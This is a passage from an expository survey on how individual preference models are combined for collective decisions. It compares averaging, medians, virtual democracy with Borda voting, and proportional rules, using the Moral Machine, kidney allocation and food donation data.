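| Simulated | 10 | 5 | 93.9% |
| Simulated | 20 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Moral Machine | 23 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Moral Machine | 23 | 10 | 95.1% |

The figures for simulated voters are the levels of agreement reached as the number of voters grew. The simulation used the voters' true weights, so it tested only the summarising step. The Moral Machine test used 3,000 decisions and the fitted weights.

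Noothigattu and colleagues found the small loss in the simulation surprising, but their choice of voters explains much of it. The simulated weights are normally distributed around a shared mean, so Pivato's result applies. If m is the shared mean and d the difference between two alternatives' feature vectors, the share of a large simulated electorate that prefers the first alternative is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\cdot d}{\sqrt{1+\lVert d\rVert^2}}\right).$$

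This is above 50% exactly when m·d is positive, so the average and the majority agree on every pair. The remaining disagreements arise because the Borda count can differ from pairwise majorities when there are more than two alternatives, and because the numbers of voters and sampled rankings are limited. The simulation contains no opposed camps and no small group with unusually long vectors, the cases where averaging fails.

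Even in this favourable population, the summary model overestimates how much people agree. With one feature, a mean weight of 1 and a lead of three units, the formula gives the leading alternative 83% of the votes, while the summary model gives it 99.9%. A test that records only the winner would not detect this error, because the winner is the same in both cases.

The Moral Machine result is more informative in one respect, because the visitors' models were not drawn from a convenient distribution. Each visitor counts equally in the mean profile, so agreement of 98.2% suggests that a few very long vectors seldom made the average disagree with most of the other models. But the figure covers all the test decisions, so if most of them were easy, it could hide frequent errors on the divisive ones. Feffer and colleagues look only at cases where two groups disagree, and find that the smaller group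 wins less often than its share of the population would suggest.

The more serious limitation is that both winners come from the same fitted models. Each model is fitted to only about 14 answers, so its weights may misrepresent the visitor's views. The average and the Borda count can then agree on an alternative that the visitors would reject. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare their result with the choice of the 1.3 million actual voters, because nobody knows what they would choose.

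Researchers could partly check the averaged model using answers left out of the fitting. They could group similar dilemmas, find the option most visitors chose in each group, and see how often the model picks it. This would test the fitting and the averaging together, at least for decisions between two alternatives. For larger sets of alternatives, visitors would have to rank several outcomes, which the website never asked them to do.

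## How averaging treats minorities, and what other means do

An averaged model can match the Borda winner in 98% of decisions and still overrule the same people whenever they disagree with everyone else. Feffer and colleagues study this problem in a population of two groups, where the minority makes up a share α of the population. Members of each group share one unit-length weight vector. The study measures how often the averaged model agrees with the minority on contested pairs, which are pairs of alternatives that the two groups rank differently. Real groups are not uniform, but this simplification isolates the effect of averaging.

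### From angles to agreement

Suppose two people have weight vectors θ and ψ, separated by an angle φ. Their preferences between two alternatives x and z depend only on the signs of θ·d and ψ·d, where d = x − z. Feffer and colleagues assume that alternatives come from a spherically symmetric distribution, which is the same in every direction from the centre. The difference d between two independent draws is then equally likely to point in any direction.

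Only the part of d that lies in the plane of θ and ψ matters, and its direction is uniform over 360°. The first person prefers x if this direction is within 90° of θ, and the second prefers x if it is within 90° of ψ. These two half-circles overlap except for two wedges of φ degrees each, where the two people disagree. The wedges cover 2φ out of 360°, so

$$\text{share of pairs on which they agree} = 1 - \frac{\varphi}{180^\circ}.$$

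People with vectors at right angles agree on half of all pairs, and people with opposite vectors agree on none.

The pantry example shows how much depends on spherical symmetry. The volunteer's and the director's vectors are 16° apart, so the formula predicts agreement on 91% of pairs. On the four pantries they agree on only three pairs out of six. The poorer pantries are all farther away, so every choice involves the one trade-off on which the two people differ. A better angle takes account of how the features vary together:

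$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\psi}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top}\Sigma\,\psi}},$$

where Σ is here the covariance matrix of the alternatives' features. With this angle the formula is exact for normally distributed features, whatever their units. For the four pantries the corrected angle is 108°, which predicts 40% agreement. Two people whose weights look almost the same can therefore be strongly opposed on the decisions that actually come up.

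Baharav and colleagues make the same assumption, which they call natural in many settings, and give percentiles of independent features as an example. The example isn't strictly correct, because percentiles fill a cube rather than a ball, but with two features the directions of the differences stay within 5% of uniform. Correlation between features is a more serious problem.

### A minority of 30%

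Now suppose the minority has 30% of the population and its vector is 120° from the majority's. With the majority's vector at (1, 0), the arithmetic mean is

$$0.7\,(1,\,0) + 0.3\,(-0.5,\,0.866) = (0.55,\,0.26),$$

which points 25.3° away from the majority. The minority wins a contested pair exactly when the mean disagrees with the majority, so its share of contested pairs is 25.3/120, or 21%.

The angular mean minimises the weighted sum of squared angles instead of squared distances. For a 70% majority and a 30% minority that are 120° apart, a mean lying a degrees from the majority gives a sum of 0.7a² + 0.3(120 − a)², which is smallest at a = 36°. The minority then wins 36/120, or 30%, of the contested pairs. By the same calculation, a minority with share α wins exactly that share of the contested pairs whenever the angle between the two groups is below 180°.

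| Angle between the groups | Minority's share of contested pairs, arithmetic mean | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 30% |
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
| 120° | 21% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean does worst when the groups disagree most. The part of the minority's vector that points against the majority's only shortens the mean, which doesn't affect any ranking. Only the perpendicular part changes the mean's direction, and it shrinks to zero as the groups approach complete opposition.

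Averaging does not have this defect when a group divides a budget. Baharav and colleagues note that economists treat the arithmetic mean as the standard proportional method for this problem. If 30% of residents want to spend all the money on parks and 70% want to spend it all on roads, the average gives parks 30%. The money can be split in those proportions, but a ranking rule with 70% of its weight on one side and 30% on the other follows the larger side.

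### When groups misreport their weights

Feffer and colleagues also let each group choose which vector of length one to report. Each group wants the average to point as close as possible to its true vector, because this maximises its share of decisions.

Whatever the minority reports, the majority can cancel it. If the 30% minority reports honestly, the majority reports a vector 21.8° from its true one, on the side facing away from the minority:

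$$0.7\,(0.929,\,-0.371) + 0.3\,(-0.5,\,0.866) = (0.5,\,0).$$

The average now points exactly where the majority wants it, and the minority loses every contested pair.

The minority has less power. It can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or 25.4° when its share α is 30%. To reach this limit, it must report a vector at right angles to the resulting average. For a strongly opposed minority, this means reporting more moderate preferences than it holds. When the two groups' true vectors are 170° apart and both report honestly, the minority turns the average by only 7.3°. If it instead reports a vector 115.4° from the majority's, it turns the average by 25.4°, and the share of contested pairs decided its way rises from 4% to 15%.

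A pure equilibrium is a pair of definite reports such that neither group would gain by changing its own. The majority wins every contested pair in a pure equilibrium, because otherwise it would switch to a report that cancels the effect of the minority's report. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the true vectors are less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)) apart, which is 154.6° in the example. In that equilibrium, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority reports one 25.4° from its true vector, on the side away from the minority's report.

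Beyond that angle, the groups never stop changing their reports. Once the majority leans to one side, the shorter way round the circle to the minority's true vector runs past the majority's other side. The minority then starts pulling in that direction, and the majority has to lean back. The closer the groups are in size, the smaller the angle at which this starts. With a minority of 49%, no pure equilibrium exists above 106°.

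Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to coordinate their misreporting, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. That seems plausible for a charity with 19 stakeholders. In a population of 1.3 million, no one person's answers noticeably move the average, so people have little reason to misreport. People also answer comparisons rather than report vectors, so to misreport successfully they would have to answer dozens of questions as if they held someone else's weights.

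The angular mean can also be manipulated. If the minority at 120° claims to be at 150°, the angular mean moves from 36° to 45°, and the minority wins 37.5% of contested pairs instead of 30%. If the minority is honest, the majority can claim to be 51.4° farther from it than it really is and again win every contested pair. Baharav and colleagues assume honest reports throughout.

### Medians and random dictatorship

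Medians are the usual defence against manipulation. The coordinate-wise median takes the median weight on each feature separately. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that no single voter can gain by misreporting under this method, although a coordinated group can. But if voters form two groups of unequal size, and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is the majority's vector. The minority then loses every pair on which the groups disagree, even when everyone reports honestly.

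The coordinate-wise median can also give a nonsensical result. If three voters each care about a different feature, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median weight on every feature is zero, so the collective model is indifferent between all alternatives. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the voters' vectors, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) describes this kind of result as more desirable, and notes that the geometric median is always a weighted average of the voters' vectors.

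A voter's influence on the geometric median doesn't depend on how far away her vector is. According to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), moving a voter's vector directly away from the median leaves the median unchanged. One very long vector therefore can't shift the geometric median far, although it can shift the plain average far. A voter can still gain by misreporting her direction. When there are two groups and the members of each share the same vector, the geometric median also equals the majority's vector.

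*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It fits a separate reward function to each person and judges a model's behaviour by a cautious estimate of its median score across people. The amount a person can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the amount of comparison data. The tradeoff is a looser guarantee on quality. The bound on the loss is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n) for k people, so beyond some point, adding people without collecting more data makes the guarantee worse.

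Random dictatorship picks one person at random and uses her weights for everybody. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only if its author is picked, and then it hurts her. The minority's weights are picked with probability α, so its expected share of contested pairs is proportional to its size. But in any one draw, one group gets everything. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have long found the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. A new draw for each decision would spread the wins over time, but identical cases could then be decided differently.

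### Proportional agreement without a lottery

Baharav and colleagues look for a single fixed weight vector that gives everyone a proportional share over time. Their population has any number of voter types, and type i makes up a share α<sub>i</sub>. The collective vector ranks batches of alternatives, such as all the pantries that could take tonight's donation. A type is entitled to agree with the collective ranking on a share α<sub>i</sub> of all pairs, on average over many batches. The long-run proportionality level is the result for whichever type does worst:

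$$\min_i \; \frac{\text{expected share of pairs on which the ranking agrees with type } i}{\alpha_i}.$$

A vector satisfies long-run individual proportionality if this level is at least 1.

The arithmetic mean scores zero, the lowest possible level, when two groups of unequal size are exactly opposed. No method can guarantee a level above 1, because when two groups of equal size are exactly opposed, each pair can be decided in favor of only one of them, so they cannot both get more than half.

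The entitlement is a weak protection because it covers all pairs, including those on which everybody agrees. At 120° the two groups agree on a third of pairs, so a rule that copied the majority's vector would give the 30% minority more than its entitlement while overruling it on every contested pair. The arithmetic mean has a level of 1.58 in this case because it matches the minority's preference on 47% of all pairs, although it does so on only 21% of the contested ones. For a minority of this size, the arithmetic mean first violates the criterion when the groups are about 146° apart. Baharav and colleagues acknowledge that agreed pairs inflate the levels, and for two groups they also plot a version restricted to contested pairs.

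### Why the angular mean always passes

Baharav and colleagues' main theorem is that the angular mean satisfies long-run proportionality for every population if the alternatives are spherically symmetric. By the agreement formula, type i gets its entitlement if the collective vector is within (1 − α<sub>i</sub>) · 180° of its own vector. For a type that makes up 30% of the population, the limit is 126°. They prove that the angular mean stays within each type's limit by showing that any vector outside one can be improved.

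Suppose the angular mean were l = 150° from the 30% type. Moving the mean away from that type by s = α<sub>i</sub> · 360° = 108°, along the great circle through both vectors, would take it past the point opposite that type and leave it only 102° from the type on the other side.

This move also changes the angles to all the other types. Their increase is limited because a triangle on a sphere has a shorter third side than a flat triangle with the same two sides and the same angle between them. The law of cosines for flat triangles therefore gives an upper bound for each new squared angle. The bound contains a term proportional to s and a term in s². The terms proportional to s cancel in the weighted sum over all types, since otherwise a tiny step would have reduced the sum and the starting point would not have been a minimum. What remains is that the whole sum changes by at most

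$$2s\,\big[(1-\alpha_i)\,180^\circ - l\,\big].$$

This is negative whenever l exceeds the limit, so the new vector would have a smaller sum than the supposed minimum, which is impossible. The bound was already known for vectors in a plane, and Baharav and colleagues extend it to any number of features.

Squaring the angles is essential. With two groups, minimising the plain sum of angles gives the majority's vector. Squaring gives large angles disproportionate weight, so the minimum moves towards the group that is farther away.

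The guarantee has drawbacks when groups are almost opposed. Suppose the majority's weights on two features are (1, 0) and the minority's are (−1, 0). The angular mean is then 54° from the majority, at either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), and the choice between these equally good solutions is arbitrary. Neither group cares about the second feature, yet it gets the larger weight and settles their disputes much like a lottery would. A small change in the data can also flip the outcome. If the minority moves from 1° on one side of exact opposition to 1° on the other, the angular mean jumps by 107° and reverses 60% of all pairwise decisions, while the arithmetic mean turns by only 1.5°. Since fitted weights contain error, the angular mean can be unstable in the same situations where the arithmetic mean is least fair.

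The angular mean is also harder to calculate. It has no known formula, so it has to be found by a search, which can stop at a point that isn't the true minimum. Starting the search from the arithmetic mean usually avoids this.

### Fairness within each batch

Long-run proportionality allows a type to lose everything in one batch and recover in a later one. Baharav and colleagues also consider a stricter measure, the level of the worst-off type in each batch, averaged over batches. No fixed weight vector can guarantee a value of 1 on this measure.

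The worst-off group's average level can fall below 1 even with only three alternatives. Three alternatives form three pairs, so a minority of one third is entitled to have one pair decided in its favor. If the minority's vector is the opposite of the majority's, every pair is decided in favor of one group or the other, and the worst-off group's level is never above 1. Sometimes the three alternatives lie nearly on a line, and all three pairs are then decided in the same group's favor. The other group's level is zero in those batches, which pulls the average across batches below 1.

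The shortfall relative to the long-run level shrinks as batches grow. For n types, the smallest of which has a share α<sub>min</sub>, it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2\lfloor m/2\rfloor}},$$

where m is the number of alternatives in a batch and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of it, rounded down. With ten alternatives and two groups of 70% and 30%, the formula still allows a drop of 0.88, so it promises little for batches of realistic size. In the experiments the drops were usually moderate. With strongly divided voters and batches of ten, the angular mean's level fell from 2.8 to 2.6 on food donation data and from 3.3 to 2.1 on kidney data. A vote held separately on each batch can avoid the impossibility.

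### Real data, with and without conflict

Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on three datasets. They fitted a separate logit model for each voter, with a penalty on the squared length of the coefficient vector, then scaled each vector to length one and weighted all voters equally. The alternatives were random points on a sphere rather than real patients or pantries.

| Data | Voters | Features | Average angle between two voters | Angle between arithmetic and angular mean |
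|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 19 | 7 | 62° | 1.1° |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 8 | 57° | 1.2° |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 24 | 21° | 0.03° |

The two means are nearly identical in all three cases, so they rank less than 1% of pairs differently. Baharav and colleagues also prove a general bound on the angle between the means. For example, if all voters are within 20° of some common direction, the means are at most 3.4° apart. Baharav and colleagues describe the voters' vectors as highly similar, but this overstates the similarity in the first two datasets. An angle of 62° means that two typical food donation stakeholders disagree on about a third of pairs. The means still nearly coincide there because people differ in many directions and their differences largely cancel.

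The Moral Machine figure has a simpler explanation, which is that its 137 "voters" are countries. Baharav and colleagues pooled all the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses and fitted one vector to them. This largely removes disagreements within a country, so the small angles show that countries are similar on average but are not evidence that individual visitors are. Weighting countries equally also gives one with 1,000 responses as much influence as one with a million.

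To create more conflict, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features in each dataset on which voters' directions varied most. In the kidney data, these were past drinking and criminal records, and in the Moral Machine data, they were large women and male executives. The next table gives the long-run levels, with the share of pairs on which the worst-off voter agrees with the ranking in brackets. That share is the level divided by the number of voters, because each of the n voters is entitled to a share 1/n.

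| Data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation, all features | 11 (58%) | 11 (58%) | 11 (58%) |
| Kidney, all features | 134 (33%) | 135 (33%) | 132 (33%) |
| Moral Machine, all features | 111 (81%) | 111 (81%) | 111 (81%) |
| Food donation, two features | 1.9 (10%) | 2.8 (15%) | 0.7 (4%) |
| Kidney, two features | 0.3 (0.07%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 4.5 (1.1%) |
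| Moral Machine, two features | 0.4 (0.3%) | 1.9 (1.4%) | 0.9 (0.7%) |

With two features, only the angular mean passes on all three datasets. On the kidney data, its level is eleven times the arithmetic mean's, but the geometric median does even better.

The results are far less impressive as percentages. A lone voter among 404 is entitled to agree with the collective ranking on only a quarter of one per cent of pairs. On the full kidney data, a level of 134 means that the worst-off participant disagrees with the collective ranking on two pairs out of three. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a level of 202. On the two-feature version, the angular mean passes even though its worst-off voter disagrees with it on more than 99% of pairs. The worst-off voter under the arithmetic mean fares about the same.

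This happens because the criterion protects types in proportion to their size. If 121 of the 404 participants had exactly the same weights, they would form one type with an entitlement of 30%, but if their weights differed slightly, they would count as 121 separate types, each entitled to almost nothing. The angular mean would barely change in most cases, so it might still treat them well, but the reported level wouldn't reflect this. Grouping similar voters before measuring would make the test more meaningful, but would require deciding who counts as similar.

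The two-feature data may also exaggerate the conflict. If someone cares little about drinking or criminal records, both of her fitted weights are close to zero, and small errors can point her two-feature vector in almost any direction. Some apparent opponents may have no firm view on either feature. The ranking of the methods can also change with how much each voter counts. When Baharav and colleagues gave the voters random unequal weights, the arithmetic mean scored higher than the angular mean on the two-feature Moral Machine data, by 2.4 to 1.5.

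The best evidence for the angular mean comes from a further experiment on random groups of voters from the two-feature data, restricted to groups split into widely separated camps. As the groups grew, the angular mean's level rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the worst-off voter's share of agreement stayed about constant. The levels of the arithmetic mean and the geometric median remained near 1 or below, so the worst-off voter's share shrank towards zero. Similar tests with alternatives that were not spherically symmetric also favoured the angular mean. All of these measurements count agreement over whole rankings, but a charity sends each donation to a single pantry, and someone who agrees with most of a ranking can still object to its first choice.

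## Letting the individual models vote on each decision

The means and medians in the previous section each produce a single weight vector, so every decision uses the same trade-offs. Virtual democracy instead keeps each person's model. For each decision, the system scores the available alternatives under every model, sorts the scores into a predicted ranking for each person, and applies a voting rule to those rankings as if they were ballots those people had cast.

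Only the order of the scores affects the vote, so there is no need to compare the lengths of different people's vectors. The models can also have different forms. For example, a weighted sum and a handwritten points system can vote in the same election, although nobody could average them.

### The food donation system

Lee and colleagues used this freedom in the system they built over a year with 412 Food Rescue. They had 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. Clients of the recipient organisations did not take part. The questions described each organisation by seven features, the six mentioned earlier plus the number of donations it had received in the past three months.

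Each participant answered 40 to 50 random comparisons, and Lee and colleagues fitted a probit model to each person's answers. Participants could then write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. Thirteen of them also answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted model. At the end, 15 participants saw both of their models side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that should vote for them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

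Complete test results exist for 14 participants. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a figure of about 90% for this project, which is too high as an average. Only half of the fitted models reached that level, and the least accurate predicted 56% of answers.

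People did not always choose the more accurate model. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. An employee chose the fitted model, but she noticed that the comparisons made her think about daily operations such as travel time, while writing rules led her to emphasise poverty and income. The differences between her two models were therefore not just noise, and the way a designer asks for people's preferences partly determines which of their views are counted in the vote.

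Almost all participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. Averaging their proposals gave the employees 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, with each group's share split evenly among its members. One employee's model therefore counts more than eight times as much as one donor's. The system combines the models' rankings by Borda count and shows the top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice. Most participants welcomed this arrangement, and one employee said that a computer will never know which organisation loves peaches and makes pies from them.

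Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all organisations get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less favoured half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
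| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The donations reached poorer areas and more organisations without longer drives. This was possible because the dispatchers had not been carefully weighing distribution against driving distance. According to Lee and colleagues, they tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent donations. Improving on their choices is therefore limited evidence for voting. The only other comparison was with picking an eligible organisation at random, which spread donations even more evenly (a Gini index of 32), so it is unclear whether a vote does better than an average of the same models. The simulation also could not show whether organisations would have accepted the donations or whether volunteers would have delivered them.

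### Elections with mistaken ballots

A model that correctly predicts 83% of someone's comparisons will regularly put alternatives in the wrong order. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result with these predicted rankings as with people's true rankings.

They describe the errors with the Mallows model, which makes a predicted ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses. If σ* is a voter's true ranking and d(σ, σ*) the number of pairs that the prediction σ puts in the opposite order, then

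$$P(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z},$$

where φ is between 0 and 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At φ = 0.5, each additional reversed pair halves the probability. Values near 0 mean almost perfect predictions, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. Statisticians usually apply this model to a group that shares one true ranking, which each member perceives imperfectly. Here every voter has a true ranking of her own, and the errors come from the learning algorithm.

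A designer can measure how often the models predict comparisons correctly, but cannot measure φ directly. Two neighbours in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), so 90% accuracy on neighbours would mean φ = 0.11. Alternatives 30 places apart would then almost never be swapped, which is too optimistic. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that the measured accuracy applies to comparisons between the top alternative and the one in position κ. If κ is 10, 90% accuracy gives a φ of about 0.71, and the models order neighbours correctly only 58% of the time.

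The Borda count is robust even to errors this frequent. The probability that a model places an alternative s or more positions too high is at most φ<sup>s</sup>/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to placing it too low, so large displacements are rare. Because the Borda score adds up positions over all voters, a large error in the average is rarer still. Kahng and colleagues prove that if one alternative's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse the two falls exponentially with the number of voters. The gap needed grows only slightly faster than κ. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives, reversals quickly became rare as the difference in true scores grew.

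Rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency have no such protection. They include Copeland's rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. A variation on the pantry example shows the problem. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank the pantries A, B, C, D, the other 40 rank them B, C, D, A, and φ is 0.5.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
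|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer A to B | 60 | 46 |
| Borda score of A | 180 | 165 |
| Borda score of B | 240 | 196 |
| Borda score of C | 140 | 145 |
| Borda score of D | 40 | 94 |

The 60 voters rank A directly above B, and the models reverse the pair for a third of them. The other 40 rank B three places above A, so the models reverse the pair for only 16% of them. B gains 20 votes and loses between six and seven, which turns A's majority into a minority. The majority ranking changes from A, B, C, D to B, A, C, D, while the Borda ranking is B, A, C, D in both columns. Adding voters makes the problem worse for majority rules, because A's predicted share then settles more firmly at 46%. Kahng and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every error level between 0 and 1 and for any number of alternatives from three up.

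Robustness is a good reason to use the Borda count only if its result on the true rankings is acceptable. In the example it reliably selects B, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would do better to improve the predictions for close pairs than to switch to the Borda count.

The proof also assumes that the models err independently and equally often, but the food donation models ranged from 56% to 94% accuracy. If every model lacks the same feature, or misses the same threshold in how people think about distance, their errors all go in the same direction and adding more models doesn't cancel them. Unequal votes also weaken the averaging. Because the employees have a large share of the vote, the 23 food donation models average out independent errors only about as well as 12 models with equal votes would.

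### Why the other options matter

As the pantry example showed, removing losing alternatives can change the Borda winner. In Noothigattu and colleagues' case with five alternatives, half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The table shows the points each alternative gets from one voter in each half.

| Alternative | All five available | Only w, x and y available |
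|---|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| y | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| w | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| u | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| v | 2 + 0 = 2 | – |

x wins when all five are available, and y wins when u and v are not, although the voters are evenly split between x and y throughout. The outcome changes because u and v come directly below x in every ranking, like slightly worse versions of it. In the first half of the electorate they also separate x from y, so x's lead over y counts as three points when they are present and one point when they are not. Copeland's rule gives the same two winners, since x beats u and v in pairwise votes and loses those two victories when they drop out.

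In the food donation system, the list of possible recipients changes often. The simulation excluded organisations that did not handle the type of food on offer, or that would not be open for at least two hours before six in the evening. Two donations an hour apart could go to different pantries because a third had closed. Whoever draws up the list also has influence, because Borda scores depend on which recipients are on it. Registering two small branches of a pantry as separate recipients, each a little less convenient than the main site, could raise the main site's score.

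A designer can reduce the problem by having the models rank a fixed reference list of typical pantries along with the open ones. A closure then removes a possible winner without changing the other pantries' points. The choice of reference list affects the results, but it does so in the same way every day.

### Taking turns

The Borda count also treats each decision separately, so it doesn't compensate people who lose repeatedly. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that do. In its model, each voter approves one or more alternatives in every round, and her utility is the number of rounds in which the system picks an alternative she approves. A group that makes up 30% of the voters, and whose members share an approved alternative in half of the rounds, should get about 15% of the decisions.

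Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on an idea from the 1890s, meets a requirement of this kind. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the supporters of the chosen alternative share, with those who have the least load so far taking the most. The system picks the alternative whose supporters would each end up with the least total load. Suppose the volunteer and the donor approve only pantry A every evening and the director approves only pantry B.

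| Evening | Total paid by each supporter if A wins | Total paid if B wins | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A (tie) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | B |

After three evenings, everyone has paid one unit, and the pattern repeats. The director gets one decision in three, which matches her share of the vote.

The exact guarantee matters because a rule can meet the weaker version of the requirement even when each member of a group approves of few decisions. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four voters both approve alternative a in all eight rounds. The first also approves b, and the second also approves c. The weaker version requires that at least four decisions, half of the total, each have the approval of at least one of the two. Picking b twice and c twice is enough to meet it, although each voter then approves of only two decisions. The stronger version requires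 that at least one of the two voters approves of four.

Sequential Phragmén guarantees only the weaker version, but it needs no information about future rounds. The Method of Equal Shares guarantees the stronger version for groups that agree in every round, but it needs the number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting extends this guarantee to groups that agree only in some rounds, but it needs everyone's preferences in all rounds before the first decision. A charity that learns about each donation only when the donor calls therefore can't use it.

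Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine. They fitted one model to the answers from each country and counted its top choices in a sequence of new dilemmas as that country's approval votes. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country and used its top choices. The proportional votes distributed utility much more evenly than the single model did, except where the countries' preferences were already very similar. Chandak and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that proportional voting could avoid the majority bias that Feffer and colleagues found in averaging. However, the voters in this test are countries, so it cannot detect a minority that loses within its own country. It also measures utility by the models' predictions rather than people's actual approval.

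A compromise can be better than taking turns. In the original example with the volunteer, the donor and the director, the Borda count sends the food every evening to B, which one person ranks first and the other two rank second. Sequential Phragmén gives the director her favourite one evening in three and her last choice on the other two, because approvals of top choices alone don't show that B is everyone's first or second choice. Sequential Phragmén also counts every round equally, so a group can win its share of trivial decisions and lose the ones it cares about. It also treats identical cases differently depending on when they arise. A pantry might accept that, but a kidney patient passed over because it was someone else's turn would have reason to object.

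### A proportional ranking

A system that produces a whole ranking can also divide influence within a single decision. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Lederer introduced in 2025, does this. It produced the most proportional rankings in Baharav and colleagues' experiments on divided voters, ahead of the angular mean.

In a simplified version, two thirds of the voters care only about distance and rank the pantries A, B, C, D, while the other third care only about poverty and rank them D, C, B, A. The groups disagree on all six pairs, so the larger group is entitled to decide four and the smaller group two. These numbers are their starting budgets. The system fills the ranking from the top, choosing each pantry by a Borda count that weights each group's vote by its remaining budget. The group that favours the chosen pantry then loses one unit of its budget for every pair this choice decides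 its way.

| Place | Budgets, distance and poverty group | Borda scores | Placed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 2 | A 12, B 10, C 8, D 6 | A | Distance group pays 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | D 4, C 3, B 2 | D | Poverty group pays 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | B 1, C 0 | B | Distance group pays 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | – | C | – |

The result is A, D, B, C, which agrees with the larger group on four pairs and with the smaller group on two. An ordinary Borda count gives A, B, C, D, which agrees with the smaller group on none.

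No weighted sum can produce this proportional ranking. Pantry C lies exactly halfway between B and D in both distance and poverty rate, so any weighted sum gives C a score halfway between theirs and cannot rank C below both. Baharav and colleagues attribute the rule's advantage over fixed weight vectors to its ability to produce such rankings and to adjust from batch to batch.

If only one pantry gets the food, though, the smaller group gains nothing, because A still comes first, as in an ordinary Borda count. A proportional ranking is more useful for a shortlist. Participants in the food donation project noticed that the top twelve often contained no group's first choice, and seven of them asked to see those first choices too. In the example, a shortlist of two would contain each group's favourite, A and D, instead of A and B.

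### What it costs to keep the election running

Voting is fast when the models are weighted sums, even with the 1.3 million models that Noothigattu and colleagues summarised instead to save computing time. Scoring ten alternatives on 23 features under every model takes about 300 million multiplications, which a current processor can do in a fraction of a second. Where that is too slow, a random sample of 1,000 models estimates any pairwise vote share to within about three percentage points, which is enough unless the vote is close. The food donation system took five seconds per donation, which hardly matters to a dispatcher. Voting would take far more computation if each model were a large neural network instead of a short list of weights.

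Storing the models raises a harder problem, privacy. An operator that uses an average can delete the individual weight vectors after computing it, but virtual democracy needs them for as long as it runs. Each one records what an identifiable person thinks about poverty, or about whose life to save. Even a group average can reveal a good deal when the group has three members. Lee and colleagues showed participants the average model of each group, and one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to food access, income and poverty. But separate models are easy to maintain, because people can replace their own when they change their minds, or withdraw it when they leave, without anyone refitting the rest.

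A vote is also harder to inspect than a list of weights. With a published θ, a pantry can calculate its own score, see which feature lost it the donation, and challenge the weight on that feature. Under a Borda count, the result depends on 23 models and on every other pantry open at the time. Baharav and colleagues give ease of inspection as a reason to prefer fixed linear rules despite their lower proportionality.

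The food donation system offers a partial substitute. For each recommended organisation, the dispatcher sees its Borda score relative to the maximum, its average rank in each stakeholder group, and any features on which it is among the top 10% of recipients. Kahng and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the groups' voting weights can work out the Borda score from the average ranks, so the explanation matches the calculation. The explanation shows a pantry which groups ranked it low, but not how much closer or poorer it would have had to be to win. To find that out, the operator would have to change the pantry's features and run the election again.

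## Fitting one model to everyone's pooled comparisons

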